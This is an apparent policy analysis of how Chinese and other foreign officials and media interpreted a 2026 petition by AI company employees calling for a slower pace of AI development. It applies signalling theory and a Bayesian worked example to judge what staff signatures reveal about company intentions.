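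The table translates the headlines and notes how each outlet described the employers.

| Outlet | Headline in English | Employers' position in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Huxiu | More than 1,100 OpenAI and Anthropic employees jointly call for AI brakes | Both companies support it, Zuckerberg disagrees |
| ifeng, finance desk | 1,100 employees of AI giants petition for the US to slow AI development | Google gives a general statement, OpenAI and Anthropic had not replied |
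| ifeng, technology desk | More than a thousand employees call on the US government to control AI development, OpenAI's chief executive Altman comments | OpenAI and Anthropic support it |
| Sing Tao Headline | More than a thousand employees of OpenAI and other technology companies urge the US government to control the speed of AI | Altman did not sign but holds a similar view |
| Nolan, in Fortune China | Leading figures in the AI industry call on the US government to regulate the pace of AI | The companies want neutral government rules |

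### The 2023 letters in hindsight

Huxiu and ifeng's technology desk compared the petition with only one event from 2023, the pause letter. Huxiu wrote that outsiders led by Elon Musk had told the companies to stop and none did, while now insiders were asking the government to step in and their bosses had joined them. The ifeng desk said Altman had reversed his position, since he had earlier avoided signing such appeals.

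Neither mentioned the extinction statement of the same year. A reader who knew that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed it would be less impressed by the sudden unity of 2026. The omission is not evidence of how Chinese outlets covered the extinction statement when it appeared, or how they covered the red-lines call and the superintelligence statement in 2025. Those texts had Chinese signatories, which may have led editors to treat them differently.

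### India, South Korea and Europe

Newspapers in India and South Korea also attributed the petition to staff. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* described the signatories as a group of employees and quoted several of their comments. It opened with the growing tensions between the US and China over AI and described Silicon Valley as already divided over open models.

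Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘AI 선두기업’ 오픈AI·앤스로픽 직원들도 속도 조절론 제기* reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had "also" called for pacing AI development. The Korean newspaper covered their request alongside Altman's remarks and Hassabis's proposal for an oversight body, and ended with Anthropic's statement. It presented the staff as joining an argument their bosses had already begun, so a Korean reader would have had little reason to think they were defying their employers.

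Neither newspaper quoted an official from its own country, so the coverage doesn't show how officials in New Delhi or Seoul read the signatures, let alone officials in Brussels or London. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on AI doesn't show how London read them either, since a government can want such a pact whatever it thinks of American engineers.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

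The Chinese government had warned that people might lose control of AI before the American employees' petition. On 24 June 2026, a month earlier, Premier Li Qiang warned an international business conference in Dalian about "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology". He said there could be serious consequences if governance did not keep pace (AFP, published in The Standard as *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*).

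Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. At a press conference on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as quoted in *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Guo also called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development. He did not deny that AI was dangerous, and he did not name Amodei or Anthropic in the remarks that Chinese and foreign reporters quoted.

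According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, China's commerce ministry made a harsher remark, calling the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. This attribution is less certain because Bloomberg mentions only the Foreign Ministry. Stan objected that the commerce ministry had treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

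If the ministry took Amodei to be speaking for the White House, it was only partly wrong. President Trump that same day dismissed the idea of slowing down, so Amodei was not stating White House policy on that point. Amodei's position on chips was much closer to official policy, since he wanted to tighten existing controls.

In an editorial on 14 September, the state-owned China Daily called the essay and the support it received from Altman and Musk a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's suspicion that the companies wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI.

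The evidence for China Daily's claims is uneven. Amodei had openly asked for tighter chip controls and wanted the democracies' lead over autocracies to be "as large as possible", so the first aim the newspaper described was already largely public. Its claim about investors is speculative. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it is not obvious that a warning about the company's own products would help the sale. The newspaper also gave no evidence that the three men had coordinated. Altman and Musk backed the essay within days, but they could have done so simply because they agreed with their rival.

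The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The newspaper argued that Amodei's real purpose was to hold back China and exclude it from global governance. But it also warned that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is Amodei's own central fear.

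All this appeared ten days before Xi Jinping and Trump were due to meet in Washington, and talks on AI safety were planned even sooner. The editorials were partly addressed to American negotiators. China Daily ended by recommending cooperation wherever "neither can manage the consequences alone" and described the coming talks as an opportunity.

### Containment on both sides of the argument

Chinese scholars gave the Global Times more detailed versions of the charge. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei asked for restrictions meant to slow China down while admitting that pacing would eventually require its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business once people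 describe its product as decisive for national security and civilisation.

Liu's argument explains why a reader in Beijing might not distinguish an executive from his company, or the company from the US government. American companies have encouraged this view by describing themselves as national assets and asking Washington to help them stay ahead of China.

For *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) interviewed Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, who was more worried about Washington than about the companies. He thought American leaders were so anxious to contain China that they might neglect safety and long-term risks, a complaint that many signatories of the pacing petition would share. Chen also took the risks seriously, listing Anthropic's four hacking incidents and OpenAI's admission that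 GPT-6 Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Two days later, the newspaper extended the argument in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted experts who thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown wanted the same thing. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because the US might lose its edge over China, and Amodei wanted to slow down without losing that edge. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said officials wanted to preserve American hegemony and companies wanted to stop their competitors from catching up. Li Yong, who studies international trade, called the slowdown a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

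To support this, Qi cited Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Qi also cited the bank JPMorgan's judgment that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were close to the leading American models and much cheaper to run.

The experts had good evidence that both American camps worry about China, since both said so. But their theory that Americans who want to speed up and Americans who want to slow down are both trying to contain China is too convenient, because it is hard to imagine an American position that would count against it. One possible example is an American company accepting a slowdown while its Chinese competitors carry on.

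Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down." In November, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Altman also said slowing down had hurt OpenAI competitively. If these claims are true, Ma was wrong, though he could answer that the delay was short.

Qi's sources dismissed the companies' warnings as a cover for commercial interests, but none of them works on AI safety. Ma analyses the telecommunications industry, and Li and Zhou Mi, another of the sources, study trade. They were better placed to judge whether a slowdown would suit American business than whether the danger was real.

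The containment argument soon spread beyond China. On 24 September, as Trump received Xi in Washington, the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated it in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The article's summary matches Qi's opening almost word for word, so it shows that Russian state media found the argument useful, but it is not an independent Russian assessment.

The Chinese officials and newspapers were responding to executives. Qi wrote of "tech giants" and Chen of "tech leaders", and neither mentioned the employees who had signed the July petition. Nor did they mention Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month and accused it of irresponsibility, although Reuters reported that warnings by two Anthropic researchers had alarmed American lawmakers. Coxon's accusation would have supported their criticism of Amodei, but he also believed that the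 danger was real, which would not have suited an article that called the warnings a pretext. The September reaction is therefore only indirect evidence of how Beijing reads staff signatures. It suggests that officials would be suspicious of any request tied to chip controls, but the petition mentions neither chips nor China.

### China's own warning about self-improving AI

On the day that Guo criticised fearmongering, the Standardisation Administration of China published the third edition of the country's AI safety governance framework, which it wrote under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator. The framework says that AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the development that had most alarmed Amodei. It says that people should watch closely for the possibility that AI's speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control".

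This is very close to the American petition, whose signatories feared that AI might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control." The framework was probably not a response to Amodei, because it came out only two days after his essay. The petition was seven weeks old by then and could in principle have influenced the drafters, but Li Qiang's speech in June shows that the government already had the same worry.

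*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026), which summarises interviews by the Guardian, reports that the new edition also covers autonomous agents and the cyberattacks that frontier models might enable. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, thought there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia was sure that Beijing would not accept a pause designed by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

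Wagner and Su can both be right, since a government may agree with a warning and reject the remedy. Beijing also sees pacing as already under way. Some analysts describe the American chip controls as pacing that the US imposed on China alone, so if China agreed to a joint slowdown while the controls stayed in place, it would be accepting two sets of limits.

Critics complain that American AI companies warn about AI while they keep building it, and China does the same. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes the spread of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments attract AI businesses with funding and cheaper rents. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said China's regulator adds rules step by step, starting with a register of algorithms in 2022 and moving this year from regulating AI's output to regulating its actions. Su thought China's central control might help it respond to a disaster,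 but Wang doubted that either government was ready for a real loss of control over AI.

Still, the framework is stronger evidence that officials are concerned than Guo's press conference is that they are indifferent. Logogram judged Chinese scientists by what they say at home, and by that standard a technical document from a domestic standards body counts for more than a remark to foreign reporters ten days before a summit. But the drafters recommended vigilance about self-improving AI, which is much weaker than agreeing to limit it.

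### The Hong Kong forum

Senior Chinese experts gave a more considered answer after the companies' appeals of 30 November, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Kanchwala describes the forum, drawing on reporting by the South China Morning Post. The headline calls the experts "Chinese leaders", but they were scientists and academics, though some advise the government. Fortune China similarly overstated the rank of the petition's signatories.

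Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, the kind that the petition's signatories fear most. Scientists at the 2024 dialogue in Beijing had proposed a similar red line, on systems that improve themselves without human approval.

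Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. This was the forum's clearest challenge to the companies' motives, but it concerned executives. Most of the petition's signatories have no power over their company's strategy, although many presumably own shares in it.

Gong's alternative, leaving the pace to the market, is not obviously safer, because it would preserve the competitive pressure that worried the petition's signatories. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation. That comparison supports the Americans' position as much as his, because aviation regulators approve a new aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. Gong also wanted the law to require companies to report incidents, which is stricter than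 anything in the petition.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that developers of the most advanced models might be unable to predict when a model will exceed its limits. This complicates Gao's approach, since regulators cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if developers can't tell which ones those are. Xue and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI had both signed the 2025 red-lines call, but Kanchwala does not report that Xue or anyone else at the forum mentioned the American company staff who had signed it.

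The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and they thought China and the United States could work together on safety. After the September summit, the two governments had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Gong wanted them to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents a country must report. By early December it was unclear whether either arrangement was working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

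## What a staff signature can tell a foreign government

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials and state newspapers responded to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman but almost entirely ignored the employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July. A foreign ministry that wants to use those signatures has to decide for itself how much weight to give them. Political scientists have studied a similar problem for decades, since states can rarely see each other's intentions and often have reasons to misrepresent their own.

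### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is behaviour that observers believe is linked to the sender's real abilities or intentions, which makes it hard to fake. A signature on a petition is a signal from the person who signs. The computing power a company devotes to safety research is closer to an index, because a company that only wanted to look careful would still have to pay for it.

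To an outsider, the opinions of a company's staff can look like an index of the company, because the staff have seen the models and no press office chose what they think. But Jervis also recognised that people can manipulate an index once they know that others rely on it. When OpenAI helped to word the pacing petition, part of this apparent index became a signal from the company, whether or not OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. And if Anthropic attracts people who already fear AI, a foreign government that sees many worried employees there may mainly be learning whom the company recruits.

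### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for a leader to make a signal believable. The leader can sink costs by paying up front, for example by mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment, so that voters and other domestic audiences will punish any retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

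Employees give up very little by signing a petition unless their employer objects. They give up more by resigning. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's military contract in early 2026. *AI #195*, which Zvi published the week Anthropic went public, notes that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, later pledged to donate his equity. Until Coxon hands over the shares, the pledge binds him only because he would lose face by keeping them. It does answer the suspicion that people warn about AI to raise the value of their own stock. But it is evidence of what Coxon believes, and he no longer works at Anthropic.

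An employee cannot commit her employer to a position. The company has to do that itself, by making a public promise that others, including its own staff, could punish it for breaking. A long list of signatories therefore gives a foreign government a rough idea of how many employees might object if the company went back on an endorsement. That may be more useful than anything the list reveals about the company's beliefs.

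Researchers at CSET, a centre for technology and security policy at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). One of them, Helen Toner, was then on OpenAI's board. They also used two mechanisms that *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) had added to Fearon's. Instalment costs come in the future, as when a developer agrees to ongoing verification or to account for the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs come immediately, but the sender can recover them later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

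A signature fits neither description well, but some company decisions fit at least one. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would impose an instalment cost for as long as they stayed. CSET's own example was Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable model. The researchers took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that followed ChatGPT. By 2026 Anthropic was competing with OpenAI to have the best model on the market, so even a sincere costly signal can go out of date.

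CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. That difference could easily mislead a foreign reader of the pacing petition. For example, an official from a country where public dissent can end a career might overrate the courage of an OpenAI engineer who signed with her employer's approval.

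### Employees as an opposition

Governments also learn about a rival from its domestic critics. In the crises described in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998), the government and the opposition party each declare whether they support using force, and the rival state considers both declarations. An opposition that wants to win the next election would want to attack a government whose threat was a bluff, so if it supports the threat instead, the rival has more reason to believe the threat. Ramsay reaches a similar conclusion in *Politics at the Water's Edge* and attributes the opposition's credibility to the fact that democratic parties compete in public.

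Like an opposition party, critical employees and former employees have reason to contradict a company that is lying. Suppose Anthropic told foreign governments that it would accept a treaty limit on training. If Coxon, its former employee and critic, said he believed the company, his statement would be stronger evidence than signatures from fifty contented engineers.

Employees differ from opposition parties in other ways. They do not stand for election against their bosses, so an engineer who misjudges her employer's intentions has less to lose than a party that misleads voters. She may also know less than an opposition leader, since few engineers see the company's lobbying plans.

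Fearon and Schultz were mainly concerned with threats, whereas a company that supports binding limits is offering reassurance. A determined state often loses little by threatening war if its rival gives way. Reassurance usually requires even an honest sender to give up something that a dishonest one would keep. A company that sincerely wants to slow down still loses weeks to its competitors when it delays a training run. Foreign governments should therefore expect convincing reassurance to hurt the company, and a petition that doesn't hurt it can't reassure them much.

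Foreign governments would also have to negotiate with Washington, whatever the companies wanted. CSET's researchers thought that compatible messages from government and industry could make a commitment more credible. In 2026 the messages conflicted because the White House dismissed the slowdown that OpenAI and Anthropic said the world might need.

### A worked example

Suppose officials in a foreign ministry want to estimate how likely an American company is to accept binding international limits on its most advanced models. They begin with a probability of 0.30, which is illustrative because nobody has measured it.

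They then learn that a few of its employees have signed a call for such limits. A company with thousands of employees will nearly always have a few who would sign, whatever its leaders think. The officials put the chance of seeing these signatures at 0.9 if the company is willing and 0.8 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

(0.30 × 0.9) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.33

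The table repeats the calculation for a corporate endorsement, again starting from 0.30, and then for lobbying against the limits by the same company.

| Evidence | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few staff signatures | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Corporate endorsement | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Contrary lobbying after the endorsement | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

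A company's endorsement of a risk statement is stronger evidence than a staff signature that the company would accept international limits, because an unwilling company is less likely to give one, though it might still endorse a vague text for the publicity. If the company also lobbies against the limits, a foreign government's estimate of its willingness should fall slightly below where it started. Lobbying deserves this weight only if it opposes the limits themselves, so a request for pre-emption of state laws would not count.

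OpenAI's endorsement of the pacing petition adds little to the evidence from the petition itself, because OpenAI helped word the petition and so was almost certain to endorse it, whether it was willing to accept limits or only wanted to seem so. If the petition and the endorsement were separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as the endorsement in the table, they would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.53 and then to 0.75. But suppose that, having helped with the wording, OpenAI would endorse the petition with probability 0.98 if it was willing to accept limits and 0.95 if it wasn't. The endorsement would then raise the estimate only from 0.53 to 0.54. Similarly, Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the red-lines call, the superintelligence statement and the pacing petition, but his three signatures are still one person's opinion.

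A signature that is riskier for the employee can count against the company. When 15 OpenAI employees supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, they took a risk, because OpenAI opposed the bill. Suppose such an open revolt has a probability of 0.2 at a willing company, where staff have less to revolt against, and 0.5 at an unwilling one. Seeing it would lower the estimated probability that the company is willing from 0.30 to about 0.15. The officials would learn that the employees were sincere, and also that their employer probably needed persuading.

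The conclusion depends heavily on the officials' initial estimate. A government that gave the company only a 0.10 chance of being willing would raise that to 0.23 after the endorsement and lower it to 0.09 after the lobbying. Officials in London and Beijing could therefore see the same evidence, agree on how strong it was and still disagree about OpenAI.

### When staff opinion changes what a company does

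Even if signatures reveal little about what a company wants, employees may be able to change what it does. *Opposition Politics and International Crises* (Shea, Teo and Levy, 2014) modified Schultz's approach by giving the opposition political resources it can use to influence policy. AI researchers have such a resource because they can withdraw their labour.

In 2018, Google employees petitioned their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage with AI, and to promise never to build warfare technology. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reported more than 3,100 signatories, including dozens of senior engineers. The title of Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a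 higher total. Google's parent, Alphabet, then had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed. More than a dozen resigned, according to a report cited by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but withdrew that promise in February 2025. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years but did not deprive the Pentagon of the technology, so a foreign government worried about American capabilities would have gained little.

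OpenAI's employees had far more leverage in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Within three days, 747 of the 770 had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They could risk making the threat because Microsoft had promised them all jobs, according to the letter, quoted in Personnel Today. OpenAI announced Altman's return on 21 November, four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, lost their seats.

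The revolt showed what nearly the whole staff could achieve, but it concerned who should run OpenAI. After the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" (Fortune, 2023), employees used their greatest show of strength to bring him back. A foreign government should bear this in mind if it looks to staff as a check on the chief executive.

In late February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter urging both companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that the organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) counted 573 signatories at Google and 93 at OpenAI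 by 28 February, and Nolan put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and staff and customers objected to the deal. He admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On 2 March the company announced new terms that forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

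This is close to what Fearon meant by tied hands. Altman had made a public promise, and his staff and customers punished him when he appeared to break it. But the concession probably required little sacrifice. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the original contract already protected the same limits, and that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The amendment did not tighten the terms on autonomous weapons. It also covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", so people in other countries gained no protection.

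Google's staff got less when more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai on 27 April to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). News that Google had signed a contract for "any lawful government purpose" came within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a term that gives the company no right to veto lawful government decisions.

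In the table, the 2026 shares are the signatures counted on 28 February divided by the headcounts Axios reported that week, which were nearly 200,000 at Alphabet and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI.

| Case | Signatories | Share of staff | Departures or threats to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Over 4,000 | Under 5% | More than a dozen resigned | Contract lapsed, weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
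| OpenAI, November 2023 | 747 | 97% | Nearly all threatened to join Microsoft | Altman reinstated |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 93 | About 1% | At least one resignation | Surveillance terms tightened |
| Google, February 2026 | 573 | About 0.3% | None reported | Classified contract signed in April |

The number of signatories does not explain these outcomes. OpenAI changed its contract in 2026 when about 1% of its staff had signed, while Google went ahead despite several hundred signatures and the support of some senior managers. OpenAI had a recent public promise to defend and was losing customers. Google had already dropped its pledge on weapons, and by April it could point to rivals that had accepted similar terms.

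Google had also made protest harder. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought layoffs had weakened technology workers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* is more optimistic, because so few people can do frontier research that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to leave. Both may be right, since a company that can replace most of its engineers would still struggle to replace the small group that designs its next model.

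In all these cases the company could meet the demand by itself. But only governments can agree to international limits, so employees could at most change what their company asks governments for. The signatories of the pacing petition did not threaten to withhold their work if OpenAI or Google lobbied against such limits. A foreign government would learn more from a threat like that by a few dozen senior researchers than from another thousand signatures.

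### The best evidence for each reading

Anthropic provides the best evidence that signatures reflect what a company believes. Its chief executive and several co-founders signed the pacing petition, and the company has given up money for related principles. When it refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, the administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to Axios, OpenAI's Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its own training.

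An official who already knew all this would learn little more from the signatures of ordinary staff. They would be most useful if they predicted a company's future position, but their record is mixed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had joined the red-lines call by mid-2026, shortly before OpenAI endorsed the pacing petition. But Altman and many of his staff signed the extinction statement, and two years later he told Congress that mandatory government approval of AI systems would be disastrous.

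The Google letter of April 2026 is the clearest recent case of dissent, because the company did the opposite of what its employees had asked. Disagreements over international limits are milder. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the pacing petition, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. He expressed more alarm than OpenAI did in its official statement, but the company had endorsed the same petition.

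Facts about the models and how the company manages them would be more valuable to foreign governments than dissenters' names, but dissenters rarely share such facts. When current and former staff published the "right to warn" letter in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. Confidentiality agreements were part of the reason they gave so few.

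The critic Gary Marcus supports the view that the warnings are a campaign in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He notes that OpenAI announced in 2019 that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release, and that several people behind the announcement, including Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic. Marcus accuses Anthropic of repeating the trick by stirring up alarm about a model and then selling it with some guardrails added. He also doubts that Anthropic would ever use the option to pause on its own.

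Marcus's argument explains the publicity well, but it doesn't easily explain Anthropic's losses. A company that wanted only attention didn't need to lose its government contracts, or to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, as Anthropic said it had done in November. The delay was still far shorter than the pause Marcus had in mind.

A leaked draft of a federal AI bill is more damaging to Anthropic. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says the company had been quietly circulating the draft. Under it, the commerce secretary could halt a model's training only by personally approving a detailed case and taking it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the order would lapse after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish safety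 plans or report incidents.

The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay of 30 November, in which he argued that regulators should be able to block training and that most stricter state laws should remain in force. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or the draft may have been an opening offer to legislators who would accept nothing tougher. Wiblin was arguing for more pressure on AI companies, so he had reason to stress the worst clauses. A company that opposed all limits would probably not have drafted a power to stop training. Still, a foreign official should give more weight to these clauses than to the 533 Anthropic names on the petition, because legislators could have enacted the clauses.

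### Observations that would separate the readings

Each reading predicts something different about the people who sign and about what their employer does next.

| Observation | Evidence about the firm | Dissent | Part of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Includes the people who decide company policy | Policymakers in the company stay away | Well-known executives lead the list |
| Share of staff | High among researchers, in many teams | Often small, or concentrated in a few teams | High after encouragement from managers |
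| Cost to the signatory | Low | High, with some anonymity and resignations | Low |
| Employer's response | Endorses the text, then changes its own conduct | Refuses or stays silent, and may restrict staff | Praises the text and carries on as before |
| Later lobbying | Seeks binding limits that would apply to itself | Keeps opposing what the staff asked for | Supports limits in general but weakens specific bills |

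The signatories' rank, the share of staff who sign and what they risk by signing can help an observer recognise dissent. These signs do little to distinguish a sincere company from one running a campaign, because both would let senior people sign and neither would punish anyone for it. The share of staff is also a weak guide unless the observer knows how many signatories are researchers.

The employer's later conduct is more informative, but it takes longer to appear and is harder to see from abroad. American lobbying reports leave out which side a company took, and the draft bill attributed to Anthropic became public only through a leak. A foreign government would need to compare what its embassy hears from a company with what the company tells Congress and the state legislatures. Any difference would matter more than the company's reply to a petition.

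A government could also create a test instead of waiting for one. CSET's researchers recommended dialogues and tabletop exercises with allies and competitors so that each side could learn how the other interprets its signals. At one of these, British or Chinese officials could show a company a draft clause, such as a cap on unsupervised self-improvement with foreign inspection, and ask it to support that clause before Congress. A company that meant its endorsement would find it easier to agree than an insincere one would. Refusal would be harder to interpret, since even a sincere company might not want to back a foreign government's proposal against the wishes of the White House.
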